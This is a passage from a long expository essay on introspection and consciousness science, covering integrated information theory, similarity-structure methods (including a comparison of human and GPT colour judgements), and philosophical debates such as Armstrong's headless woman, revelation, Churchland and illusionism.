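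*Recognizing Mind Wandering* (2026) applies the approach to meditation in which people keep their attention on one thing and bring it back when it strays. An example much simpler than the researchers' models shows what they could learn. Suppose one meditator typically stays focused for 20 seconds and then wanders for 10 before she notices. Another stays focused for 40 seconds and wanders for 20. If they are asked to report what their minds are doing whenever a beep sounds at random, both will report wandering at about a third of the beeps, and they will seem equally distractible. But if they also press a button whenever they notice their minds wandering, the first will press it about twice a minute and the second about once. Together, the two kinds of report reveal how long each person's mind typically wanders before she notices. Researchers can then look for brain activity that lasts about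 as long.

The model makes a vague description such as "I drift off a lot" precise enough to test, but researchers still need a linking proposition. If a quantity called precision rises when people say they are concentrating, the model has predicted their reports, and researchers must then argue that this quantity corresponds to what concentrating is like. They should also check that the model predicts new reports and recordings better than a simpler model with no terms for experience.

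### When the recording and the report disagree

Suppose a brain scanner one day detects a pattern that nearly always appears when people say they have a mental image. If the pattern appears when a woman says she has no image, she may have overlooked one, but the scan alone would not prove it.

As with markers of pain, though, researchers would have learned what the pattern means from people's reports. A neural measure calibrated on reports cannot by itself show whether those reports are true. If the pattern agrees with the woman's reports on 90 trials out of 100, the pattern may be misleading on the other ten, or she may have made ten mistakes, and the record would be the same. Even perfect agreement would not show that she was right, because a computer trained on reports that contain a consistent mistake will reproduce it. A scanner could perhaps have predicted when Külpe would report a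 thought without images, but it could not have shown whether he had missed a faint image.

The same problem affects the inner-speech study. Spontaneous inner speech increased activity in a brain area that processes sound, so perhaps the participants were hearing a voice in their heads and wrongly called it speaking. Researchers can't settle this with the recordings, because they would first need to know which activity goes with imagined hearing, and for that they would have to rely on people who say they are imagining a sound.

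Researchers can still use a measure to correct some reports if they assume that most reports are right. For example, a person's eyes may have drifted left hundreds of times when she reported leftward motion. If they drift left again but she presses the key for right, she has probably pressed the wrong key. This method can correct occasional slips but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

Brascamp and colleagues needed to know whether people who couldn't detect switches between the two eyes' dots still saw only one eye's dots at a time. They showed each eye a different number of dots and asked how dense the pattern looked. The answers tended to match the number shown to one eye rather than a blend of the two. Because the experimenters knew both numbers, they could check these answers without relying on anyone's ability to notice a switch.

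Such tests show what information a person's brain was using, which may differ from what she experienced. Block notes that rivalry can occur even between patterns that people cannot see at all.

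## Theories of consciousness that start from the structure of experience

Most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain and ask which of its activities accompany experience. Others start by describing how the parts of experience relate to one another, then ask what kind of brain could have matching relations. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, begins with features that its supporters think every experience must have. Researchers who take the structural approach compare experiences, for example by asking people how similar two colours look.

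Both depend on introspection, but IIT requires much more of it. A person can judge that red looks more like orange than like blue without knowing what all possible experiences have in common.

### From axioms to a physical system

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can consistently doubt because doubting is an experience. They add five features that they consider true of every conceivable experience, and call all six "axioms". Each axiom has a matching "postulate", a requirement that any physical system with experiences must meet. They illustrate the axioms with someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, her bed and her body.

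| Axiom | In the example | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for her, not for an onlooker | It affects itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | She does not see the left of the room separately from the right | Cutting it into parts would destroy some of its causal power |
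| Exclusion | She sees the scene in front of her, not just half of it, and not the wall behind her head | It has a definite border, drawn where integration is greatest |
| Composition | She sees a wall, a bed and a body, and the body is on the bed | Groups of its units have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

A feature counts as an axiom only if nobody can conceive of an experience without it. Albantakis and colleagues leave out space, the flow of time and the sense of self, because people can conceive of experiences without them and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

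The theory measures integration by calculating how much a system would lose if someone cut it apart. Suppose that units A and B are each on or off, and that each copies the other's last state. If A is on now, B will certainly be on next. If you replace the link from A to B with random noise, B will be on only half the time. In a simplified version of the theory's measure, the loss is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If each unit instead copied only its own last state, cutting the links between them would change nothing, and according to IIT the pair could not share an experience.

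A larger system can be cut in many ways, and its integrated information, written φ, depends on the cut that disrupts it least. A group of units is conscious if its φ is higher than that of any overlapping group. Albantakis and colleagues propose that the group's experience is identical to its "cause–effect structure", meaning all the causes and effects among its units, taken singly and in combination.

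### Why space feels extended

Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, applied the theory to the feeling that space is spread out. They chose this feeling because people can describe some of its structure, whereas they can say only that blue looks blue.

If you look at an empty sky, you can pick out a "spot" of any size anywhere in it. Haun and Tononi describe four relations by which these spots form an expanse. Each spot overlaps itself. It also partly overlaps others, and the shared area is another spot. Two overlapping spots together make a larger one. Finally, spots contain smaller spots and lie within larger ones. A spot's location is the set of larger spots that contain it, as a postal address places a house in a street, a town and a country.

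They looked for the same relations in a simulated row of eight units, A to H, each linked to itself and its immediate neighbours. Eight units can form 255 groups. For each group, a computer checked whether it had a cause and an effect that would be partly lost if the group were cut up. 133 groups passed, which is exactly the number of groups with no gap wider than one unit. C and E pass as a pair because they both affect D, but A and H don't because they affect no unit in common.

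The groups that passed relate to one another much as spots do. CDE and DEF overlap in DE and together make CDEF, and both DE and CDEF also passed. Of the 133 groups, 117 had the full set of relations. When Haun and Tononi scrambled the links between the units, 153 groups passed but none had the full set.

According to one account, the experience of space probably depends on areas at the back of the cortex whose cells connect in a grid. In its simulation, all eight units were off, so the account implies that silent neurons contribute to experience. This would explain why a completely dark sky still looks extended. The account also predicts that changing the connections would warp the space a person experiences, even if the activity of their neurons stayed the same.

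*Of maps and grids* (2021) contrasts a grid with a simpler network without sideways connections. Both can turn an eye towards a bright dot, but according to IIT, only the grid could support the experience of seeing the dot somewhere in space.

The simulation shows that a grid can produce the relations Haun and Tononi describe. It is weaker evidence that the brain produces spatial experience this way, because anatomists already knew about grid-like cortex and a random network is a weak comparison. The prediction about warped space would be a much better test.

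The account also depends on Haun and Tononi describing experience correctly. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021) presents the four relations as true of every conceivable spatial experience. But a person can check that a spot is there only by attending to it. Haun and Tononi infer that the unattended spots are there too. Schwitzgebel thinks a similar inference leads people to misjudge how much of a desk they see clearly. Haun and Tononi accept that introspection picks out only bundles of spots. Even their row of eight units had more than 870,000 three-way relations, too many for anyone to check by introspection.

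Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, argue that IIT's supporters have not properly checked their description of space, even against what people can report. They recommend interviewing many people with methods such as Hurlburt's and looking for what their descriptions have in common. This would at least show whether people who have never heard of the theory describe space the same way.

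### Whether the axioms can support the theory

In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, Bayne (2018) argues that each of the theory's axioms is either open to reasonable doubt or too weak to help choose between theories. Almost everyone agrees that experience exists, so that claim rules out almost no theories. The claim that experience depends only on what is inside the person would rule some out, but many philosophers deny it.

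Bayne finds the same problem with the other axioms. The information axiom is true if it means only that each experience is the particular way it is, but the same can be said of any object, such as a toaster. On a stronger reading, seeing a light screen depends on being able to see it in countless other ways, including red, green and blue. But people who have lost colour vision can still see that a screen is light. As for integration, someone can hear birdsong and feel a dull pain in her calves without the two forming a single whole in any obvious sense.

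The exclusion axiom matters most for deciding which systems are conscious, because it determines where their borders lie. Yet in *Integrated information theory*, written to correct misunderstandings of IIT, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) say this axiom is "not obvious from introspection", though they consider it a reasonable assumption.

Albantakis (2022), in *To be or to know?*, replies that axioms true of every experience have to be basic, and that critics read too much psychology into them. The information axiom, for instance, is only that an experience is specific rather than generic. This makes the axiom hard to deny, but it also supports much of Bayne's point, because if the axioms contain so little, most of the content of the physical requirements must come from elsewhere.

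IIT's supporters say they infer its requirements as a good explanation of the axioms, rather than deducing them by logic. They assume that a physical world exists and that existing physically means having causes and effects, then look for physical properties that would explain the axioms simply, precisely and testably. Bayne had already considered this defence. He compares it to seeing wet streets and inferring that it rained last night, which is reasonable only if rain explains the wet streets better than the alternatives do. In 2018 he could find no comparison with other explanations in the writings on IIT.

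This is still a serious gap. A supporter of global workspace theory could say that experience is unified because the brain makes one set of information available to all its systems at once. This would explain, without mentioning φ, why the woman does not see the two halves of her bedroom separately. IIT's supporters need to show that their explanation of unity is better, and they cannot do that by appealing to the axiom.

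In the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that the axioms and the experimental evidence could support each other. If the physical requirements correctly predict when people are conscious, that is a reason to trust the introspection behind them. The axioms would then help scientists extend the theory to cases they cannot check directly, such as patients who cannot respond. Bayne replies that he may learn what his own experience is like through introspection, but he does not see how it could show that an octopus's experience must be unified.

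### What the 2025 experiments tested

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a large test of IIT and global workspace theory based on predictions that supporters of both had agreed in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

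| IIT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Activity at the back of the brain shows what a person sees, and frontal activity adds nothing | Correct, but many other theories also predict the first part |
| Information about the picture lasts as long as the picture does | Correct for its category, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second |
| Early visual areas stay in synchrony with areas that respond to faces or objects | Wrong: any synchrony was brief |

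Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, because the theory ties the content of experience to how a network's parts affect one another. They had only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But the magnetic recordings did not show lasting synchrony either, so the shortage of electrodes does not fully explain its absence.

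None of this tests the axioms. A researcher who derives a prediction about synchrony from "experience is unitary" also has to accept the physical requirement, the formula for φ, the estimate that φ is highest at the back of the brain, and the idea that synchrony is a sign of the right connections. If the prediction fails, any one of these could be wrong. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could keep it and revise their claims about the brain areas. Success would not have confirmed the axioms either, since someone could predict lasting activity in visual areas without any view about the essence of experience.

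Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has calculated Φ, the theory's measure of the total amount of consciousness, for any real physical system. The formula isn't well defined for such systems. Researchers use substitutes, and in the best-known method they send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how varied the response is. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. Barrett and colleagues think this supports the axioms of information and integration. They add that the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well and arguably fit global workspace theory too.

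*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the *Nature* results reveal more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. Animal experiments may overcome some of those limits, because researchers can record from single neurons. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues describe plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026).

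### Turning similarity into a structure

*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) explains how the structural approach would define the look of red by its relations to other colours, such as being more similar to orange than to blue. People can easily make such comparisons, even though they find it hard to say what red is like. The approach needs no claims about all possible experiences.

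Suppose a woman rates how different each pair of three colours looks, from 0 for identical to 10 for completely different. Researchers also record how two areas of her brain respond to each colour and calculate how much each area's responses differ between colours.

| Pair | Her rating | Difference in area 1 | Difference in area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Red and blue | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
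| Orange and blue | 7 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Every difference in area 1 is a twentieth of her rating for that pair, so the activity there has the same structure as her judgements. In area 2, the activity differs most between red and orange, although they look the most alike to her. With only three pairs, an area has a one in six chance of matching her order by luck, so real studies use many more colours.

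Area 1 might still have nothing to do with her experience of colour. Bosten and Franklin (2025) point out in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* that models of basic colour signals early in the visual system predict people's similarity judgements well. The eye, the pathway to the cortex and several cortical areas all carry information about colour, and a change at any of these stages could change how similar two colours look. The activity that Ambati and colleagues found in and around the visual area hV4 has a suitable structure, but that alone does not show that colour experience arises there.

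Bosten and Franklin were replying to a 2025 study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues compared children's and adults' similarity judgements. Moriguchi and colleagues reported broadly similar "qualia structures", meaning the relations among experienced qualities, with some changes by age. Bosten and Franklin reproduced those changes by adding random error to adults' answers, using more error to simulate younger children.

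Random error can change an average because the ratings ran only from 1 to 4. Suppose adults give red and blue an average similarity of 1.2, and three-year-olds see the colours the same way but answer at random a fifth of the time. Random answers average 2.5, so the children's average will be 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.46. The children would seem to find red and blue more alike than adults do, even though they were only less careful. This removes the evidence that colour experience changes as children grow up, though it does not prove that the experience stays the same.

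### Comparing two people without colour names

Researchers can compare the woman's ratings with a man's by hiding the names of his colours and looking for the matching between her colours and his that best preserves the differences. If they instead compared the ratings for the same pairs, they would be assuming that her red corresponds to his red, which is part of what they want to find out.

His three colours are p, q and r. He rates p and q as 7 apart, p and r as 3 apart, and q and r as 6 apart. There are six ways to match his colours to hers. For each match, researchers subtract his ratings from hers, square the results and add them up.

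| Her red | Her orange | Her blue | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | p | q | 1 |
| p | r | q | 3 |
| r | q | p | 25 |
| q | r | p | 33 |
| p | q | r | 35 |
| q | p | r | 41 |

The best matching pairs her red with r, her orange with p and her blue with q. If the hidden names of r, p and q turn out to be red, orange and blue, the differences alone were enough to find the right answer.

With 93 colours, the number of possible matchings has 145 digits, so a computer cannot try them all. It uses a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* (2024) defines as finding the smallest value of

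Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the difference between colours i and j for one person, D′_kl is the difference between k and l for the other, and Γ_ik is the share of colour i that the computer matches to colour k. Using shares lets the computer adjust a matching gradually. The method can also find a rough correspondence when there is no exact one. When that study compared how materials looked to people with how people described them, the method could match broad categories of material but not individual examples.

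Kawakita, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used the method to compare people's judgements of 93 colours with those of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models did much better than two standard formulas for calculating the difference between colours, which matched only 4 and 5 of the 93 colours correctly, when chance would give about 1. The same researchers could also correctly match groups of people with ordinary colour vision to each other, but could not match colour-blind people to them.

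### What a shared structure leaves open

If the woman had rated all three pairs as 5 apart, and the man had done the same, all six matchings would fit perfectly. Her red could correspond to any of his colours, and no further ratings of those pairs would show which. The same happens with a ring of evenly spaced hues, because turning the ring by one step leaves every difference unchanged. Someone who saw each hue as others see the next one along would give the same ratings as everyone else.

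Real colours are less regular than this, which is presumably why the matching works at all. Noise can still hide small irregularities. In the example, swapping red and orange raises the mismatch only from 1 to 3. If the woman had rated red and blue as 7 apart and orange and blue as 6, the swapped version would have been the better match. The theory in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026) predicts that the structure people learn will differ from person to person, so the paper proposes testing it separately from the structure they should share.

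Even if only one matching fits, it shows only that the relations are the same. To conclude that two people's reds look alike, a researcher also has to assume that the look of a colour depends entirely on its relations to other experiences. That assumption needs an argument. For example, the language models could have learned from text which colours people find similar, so their success is not good evidence that red looks like anything to them. A supporter of the structural approach could reply that colours are also related to other experiences, such as warmth and taste, and that a complete structure would have to include these relations. Including them would make a false match less likely, but the researcher would still need the assumption.

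IIT faces a similar problem in its account of space. Reversing Haun and Tononi's row, so that A swaps places with H, would not change any group's causes, effects or overlaps. The structure might explain why an experience of space has two sides, but not why one of them feels like the left. Haun and Tononi suggest that links to areas representing the body could give visual space a centre. Such links could explain left and right only if those areas differed between the two sides of the body.

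## Arguments about whether experience could disclose its own physical basis

Nobody who attends to a toothache notices neurons firing. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the ache is not a brain process. Physicalists, who think everything about the mind is physical, reply that introspection is the wrong way to find out. The two sides disagree about when failing to notice something in an experience is evidence that it isn't there.

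### Green after-images

The green after-image that people see after staring at something red can seem to show that experience involves something non-physical:

1. When someone sees a green after-image, something is green.
2. Nothing in front of her is green, and nothing in her brain has turned green.
3. So there is a green thing that is neither in front of her nor in her brain.

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place rejects the first premise. He calls it the "phenomenological fallacy" to think that people who describe how things look are describing objects on "a peculiar sort of internal cinema or television screen". He thinks a woman who says her after-image is green means that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when looking at a green patch of light. Children first learn to describe the things around them, and only later use the same words for their experiences.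 A physiologist therefore doesn't need to find anything green in her brain, only a process of the sort that green light normally causes.

Place also explains why closer introspection would not reveal the physical basis of experience. Someone who walks into a cloud can see that it consists of droplets, but no one can see electric charges by looking closely at lightning. Scientists still identify lightning with moving charges, because the charges explain why people see a flash. They do not identify the tides with the phases of the moon, even though the two are correlated. Place thought that scientists could identify consciousness with brain processes if those processes explained people's introspective reports.

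The philosopher David Chalmers (2018) objects in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that many people reject the idea of a green object in the mind and remain just as puzzled, because they want to know why the brain process comes with any experience at all. Place has therefore probably not found the main reason consciousness puzzles people, but he is right that the after-image gives us no reason to believe in a non-physical green thing.

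### The headless woman

In an old stage illusion, a cloth hides a woman's head and she appears not to have one. David Armstrong (1968), in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism*, uses it to explain why experience seems non-physical. He thinks people reason roughly like this:

1. When I introspect, I do not perceive that my experience is a brain process.
2. So I perceive that my experience is not a brain process.
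3. So my experience is not a brain process.

The step from 1 to 2 is a mistake, like confusing not seeing a head with seeing that there isn't one. Armstrong adds that we should expect this illusion even if physicalism is true.

Failing to notice something is evidence against it only if you would probably have noticed it. In terms of odds,

odds against physicalism afterwards = odds before × P(no neurons noticed, if experience is not physical) / P(no neurons noticed, if it is)

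If introspection can never detect neurons, the probability of not noticing them is 1 whether or not experiences are physical, so the odds against physicalism stay the same. If people would notice neurons half the time were their experiences physical, that probability is 0.5 under physicalism and still 1 otherwise, so not noticing them doubles the odds against physicalism.

Chalmers says Armstrong has not explained why the illusion occurs. When someone in a crowd blocks your view of another person's head, that person doesn't usually look headless. People also don't notice neurons when they introspect on a belief, such as that Paris is in France, but the belief doesn't strike them as non-physical in the way that pain does. *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020) argues that a modified version of Armstrong's idea can account for these intuitions while accepting that experiences are real. Even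 if that version can't, Armstrong's point about evidence holds unless there is reason to think that introspection would reveal the physical nature of an experience.

### Whether having an experience reveals its nature

Some philosophers think there is such a reason. According to the revelation thesis, having an experience puts a person in a position to know its essential nature. If so, there is a direct argument against physicalism:

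1. Anyone who has a pain can know by introspection what pain essentially is.
2. If physicalism is true, pain is essentially a physical process, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres.
3. Nobody can find out about nerve fibres just by having a pain.
4. So physicalism is false.

The philosopher Colin McGinn makes this argument in a short essay, *An Argument Against Materialism*. If pain were the firing of these fibres, he writes, "introspection should reveal pain to be fibrous and staccato". Chalmers says that many opponents of physicalism, including Philip Goff, trace their view to the revelation thesis, while many physicalists, including David Lewis, regard the thesis as the main intuition they must reject.

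People drank water for thousands of years without knowing its chemical composition, so familiarity with something does not usually reveal its nature. Supporters of revelation, the thesis that introspection shows us the whole nature of an experience, reply that a pain, unlike water, is simply how it feels. Yet a woman can be certain that her tooth hurts without knowing everything that makes her pain what it is. To know that introspection had shown her its whole nature, she would have to know that there was nothing more to find, and she does not learn that by attending to the ache. The thesis also makes it hard to explain why careful philosophers still disagree about whether thinking has a phenomenal character.

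Goldstick's *In Defence of David Armstrong's Materialist Theory of Perception* (2021) rejects revelation for colour and says that people do not know the character of their colour experiences until they study the physiology of the brain. This seems too strong, since someone who knows no brain physiology can tell that red looks more like orange than like blue.

A more moderate reply is that introspection reveals only part of an experience's nature. A person might learn how red resembles other colours but nothing about the nerve cells involved, which belong to the part that introspection leaves out. The argument then fails because its first premise is only partly true. Physicalists still have to account for the part that people do know. That may be fairly easy if people know only the similarities between colours, since patterns of brain activity could resemble one another in the same ways. It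 is harder if people also know what red itself is like.

Other philosophers accept revelation and reject the second premise. They say that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, so experience could belong to the part of matter's nature that physics leaves out. Chalmers notes that this idea often leads to panpsychism, the view that some form of experience exists even in the basic constituents of matter. Defending introspection about pain in this way can therefore require a large assumption about matter.

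### Learning to introspect the brain

Paul Churchland, who came up with the story of the spy and the ice cube, thinks that people introspect their brains all the time without realising it. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), he responds to an argument by Thomas Nagel:

1. I can know my mental states by introspection.
2. I cannot know my brain states by introspection.
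3. So my mental states are not brain states.

Churchland says that the second premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If pains are brain states, then anyone who introspects on a pain is introspecting on a brain state, even if they don't know it. Similarly, someone can know that aspirin relieves pain without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid does, although the two are the same substance.

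He thinks people could also learn to recognise brain states as brain states. A child hears a chord as a single sound, but a trained musician can pick out the notes. Someone who had mastered a finished neuroscience might similarly notice her own dopamine levels or the firing rates of particular pathways.

Churchland applies this to Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson argues that she would learn something when she first saw red, so the physical facts must leave something out. Churchland replies that she might only gain a new way of representing something she already knew about. He adds that Jackson's argument would count equally against dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, because a Mary who knew everything about a nonphysical "ectoplasm" that produced experience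 would still not have seen red. Churchland also thinks that the original Mary might recognise her first sensation of red as "a spiking frequency of 90 hertz" in a particular network.

But Mary might only have learned a new description for what she was already able to detect. Churchland's own example of temperature illustrates the problem. The average energy of a gas molecule's motion through space is

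E = (3/2)kT

where T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero and k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At 21 °C, T is about 294 and E is about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A woman who is good at judging temperature by feel could learn to give her answers in joules. But if she couldn't tell 21 °C from 21.1 °C before, she still couldn't tell them apart. Churchland accepts that introspecting on brain states would feel "exactly the same" as introspecting on mental states.

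In *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, Mandik (2006) explains Churchland's view by separating the information a sensation carries from the concept a person automatically applies to it. If you replaced the degrees on a mercury thermometer with millimetres, you could use it to read the height of its own mercury. In the same way, a person could learn to think "activity in V5" whenever she had a sensation of motion (V5 is a brain area that responds to motion). Mandik admits that this might not work for everything, because knowing that a distant speck is a horse may never make it look like one.

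Even if people can learn to apply such a concept, it may be the wrong one. Lashley, for example, would presumably have taught himself to recognise his migraine aura as a disturbance in V1, and if the disturbance had begun in V3A, he could not have discovered the mistake from what he saw. His belief about the location would have come from anatomy, not introspection. *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985), a reply to Churchland, also questions whether this sort of awareness would count as introspection.

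Churchland's musicians are a better example than his thermometer, because training lets them tell apart chords that used to sound the same. Experimenters could test for a similar improvement by recording two brain states that a person cannot tell apart, telling her after each trial which one had occurred, and checking whether she learned to distinguish them. If she did, she would be detecting something new about her brain. The philosopher Gilbert Harman would expect her to fail. He thinks someone who attends to her experience of a tree finds only features of the tree, so introspection gives her no information about the experience itself that she could redescribe in terms of neurons. Mandik thinks Harman's position is weaker than Churchland's.

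### Whether the link is beyond human understanding

In 1989 McGinn argued that people may never be able to understand how the brain produces experience, even though nothing supernatural is involved. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why it produces experience.
2. Introspection shows people their experiences but not their brains, so it cannot show them this property.
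3. Observing the brain shows cells, currents and other things in space, but no experiences, so it cannot show them the property either.
4. When scientists infer something hidden from what they observe in the brain, they add only what they need to explain those observations, and they never need experience for that.
5. So people cannot discover the property.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. It covers only inferences from observations of the brain, but scientists can also look for a theory that explains those observations and people's experiences together, as Lashley did when he combined his drawings with a map of the cortex. McGinn could fairly answer that Lashley learned which disturbance went with his aura, but not why it produced any experience. But scientists have often invented concepts that neither perception nor introspection supplied, such as the electromagnetic field, and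 McGinn has not shown that they could never invent one that explains experience.

His argument is also hard to reconcile with the one in his essay. If introspection cannot show how the brain produces pain, we should expect it not to reveal the nerve fibres even if pain consists of their firing.

### Why people might notice products and not workings

Churchland and McGinn disagree about what people could learn from introspection, but both accept that untrained people do not notice their own neurons. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several reasons for this.

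In 1987 the linguist Ray Jackendoff suggested that people are conscious of an intermediate level of processing. When someone speaks, you hear a series of words. You don't notice your brain separating them from a nearly continuous stream of sound, nor do you experience the abstract structure it uses to represent their meaning. When you look at a chair, you see the surfaces facing you, but not the raw pattern of light on your retina or the description of the chair's overall shape that lets you recognise it from any side. On this view, inner speech is the audible form of a thought that the mind has worked out unconsciously. Hurlburt's participants often reported definite thoughts without any words or images, which is a problem for Jackendoff's view unless the participants missed faint ones.

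Global workspace theory suggests a different reason: only a little information at a time can reach all the brain's systems. A person adding 17 and 26 first adds 7 and 6 and needs the result, 13, for the next step, but her speech and planning systems don't need the details of how she got it. Sending out every detail would leave less room for the answer. This explains fairly well why people can report the answer but not the process that produced it.

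The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain controls attention with the help of a simplified model of it, called the attention schema. Attention is a complex competition between signals, but the model represents it as a simple awareness of things. People who describe themselves using this model will say they are aware of an apple, and will have nothing to say about competing signals. Chalmers thinks Graziano is wrong to focus on attention, because people are inclined to think they are aware of everything they perceive, not just what they attend to.

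These explanations make more sense if introspection exists to help people control what they do. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) describe a woman who realises she is strongly tempted to overeat and keeps herself away from food. She needs to know how strong the temptation is, but not which neurons are active. Kammerer and Frankish think introspection could take many forms in other minds, so the limits on human introspection may not apply to every creature that introspects.

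### Why people find consciousness puzzling

Explaining why people don't notice neurons does not explain why they think there is a special problem about consciousness. Chalmers calls the question of why brain processes come with experience the "hard problem", and the question of why people think there is a hard problem the "meta-problem". Saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, and scientists may be able to explain it without mentioning experience.

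Nobody knows how many people feel this puzzlement. In a survey that Chalmers cites, 56 per cent of professional philosophers accepted physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent rejected it. Some of the physicalists may find consciousness puzzling but think other considerations matter more. There has been little research on whether people outside philosophy share the central intuitions.

Chalmers tests other explanations as he tested Armstrong's, by asking whether they apply equally to beliefs, which puzzle people much less than pains and colours do. The comparison counts against explanations that appeal only to workings hidden from introspection, since the workings of belief are hidden too. The workspace and attention schema theories also do not, by themselves, explain why experience should seem non-physical.

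Chalmers finds it more promising to start with how the mind represents colour. A surface reflects different amounts of light at each wavelength, but the visual system can represent it more efficiently as simply green. Introspection may simplify too, by representing the complex process of perceiving green as a simple awareness of it. People also feel directly acquainted with the green and with their awareness of it, which they may not feel about a belief. Chalmers admits that this partly describes what needs explaining. The account also leaves a difference between colour and pain, because many people can accept that apples lack the simple redness they seem to have, but hardly anyone can accept that pain is an illusion.

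The meta-problem is also a test for theories of consciousness, because a process that produces experience should presumably help to explain why people talk about experience. According to integrated information theory, a computer could simulate a person's brain and produce all the same remarks about consciousness without having any integrated information. Chalmers takes this as some reason to doubt that integrated information is the basis of consciousness, though supporters of the theory could reply that different causes can produce the same remarks.

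### Illusionism

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares experience to psychokinesis, the supposed ability to move objects with the mind. If someone seems to have this ability, scientists could accept it and revise physics, explain it with known forces, or deny that it is real and work out how the trick is done. Illusionists take the third approach to phenomenal character. They think people have sensory states and can detect them, but that introspection misrepresents these complex physical states as having simple, private feels.

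Frankish distinguishes this from a weaker view, on which experiences do have phenomenal character but people are wrong about some of its features, such as whether it is indescribable. He thinks pain has only a "quasi-phenomenal" property, a physical property that typically makes people judge that they are having an experience with a certain feel. The philosopher Georges Rey compares people to a child at the cinema who thinks the cartoon animals are alive. She would not be fooled if she could see each frame separately.

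One objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience cannot be an illusion. Frankish avoids this by treating the illusion as a false representation or judgement, which need not have any phenomenal character. Chalmers rejects illusionism but agrees that it is coherent. For example, people can falsely believe that they see the whole of a desk sharply without having a matching sharp experience.

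Chalmers also agrees with Frankish that only the strong version could make the hard problem disappear. Someone who accepts that pain feels like something but denies that the feeling is private still has to explain why it feels like anything.

### The debunking argument

Illusionists can use a solution to the meta-problem to argue that people have no good reason to believe in phenomenal character. Chalmers sets out an argument of this kind:

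1. Something independent of consciousness correctly explains people's beliefs about it.
2. If so, those beliefs are unjustified.
3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are unjustified.

Some philosophers argue similarly that belief in gods is unjustified if psychology can explain it without assuming that any gods exist. The argument about consciousness would leave little reason to believe in consciousness, without implying that it does not exist.

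Nobody has yet found a complete explanation of these beliefs. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program that produced statements a little like people's remarks about consciousness. Most people would deny that such a simple program was conscious, so it offers some support for the idea that a system could make these remarks without experience. But it reproduced only a few features of what people say.

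Realists, who think phenomenal character exists, can also question what "independent" means. A neuroscientist could explain why a man believes there is a table in front of him by describing only his brain. His belief is still justified, because the table caused the brain activity. Likewise, a description of neurons may leave out the word "pain" even though pain is part of the process it describes. This reply is easiest for physicalists who agree with Place, because they think anyone who mentions the right brain process has already mentioned the pain.

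Explaining why people are right when they say they are conscious is harder for those who think the same brain activity could occur without experience. If it did, people would still say they were conscious but would be wrong, so it seems to be luck that they are right. Chalmers takes this worry seriously. He is attracted to the view that physics describes only the structure of causal processes and that consciousness itself does the causing, but he admits that some sense of coincidence remains.

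He also suggests that people's beliefs about their experiences may be justified by direct acquaintance, whatever caused the beliefs. He holds that such a belief contains the experience it is about, so explaining what someone says need not fully explain what she believes. These replies show that realism is consistent with a complete explanation of people's words. They are unlikely to persuade illusionists, who deny that anyone has this acquaintance.

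Finally, Chalmers argues from pain:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Illusionists can say their theory predicts that people will find the first premise obvious. If so, people's confidence in it does not count against illusionism, for the same reason that failing to notice neurons does not count against physicalism. But Chalmers says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they are confident about it. More introspection cannot settle this, because the dispute is about whether introspection can be trusted on this point.

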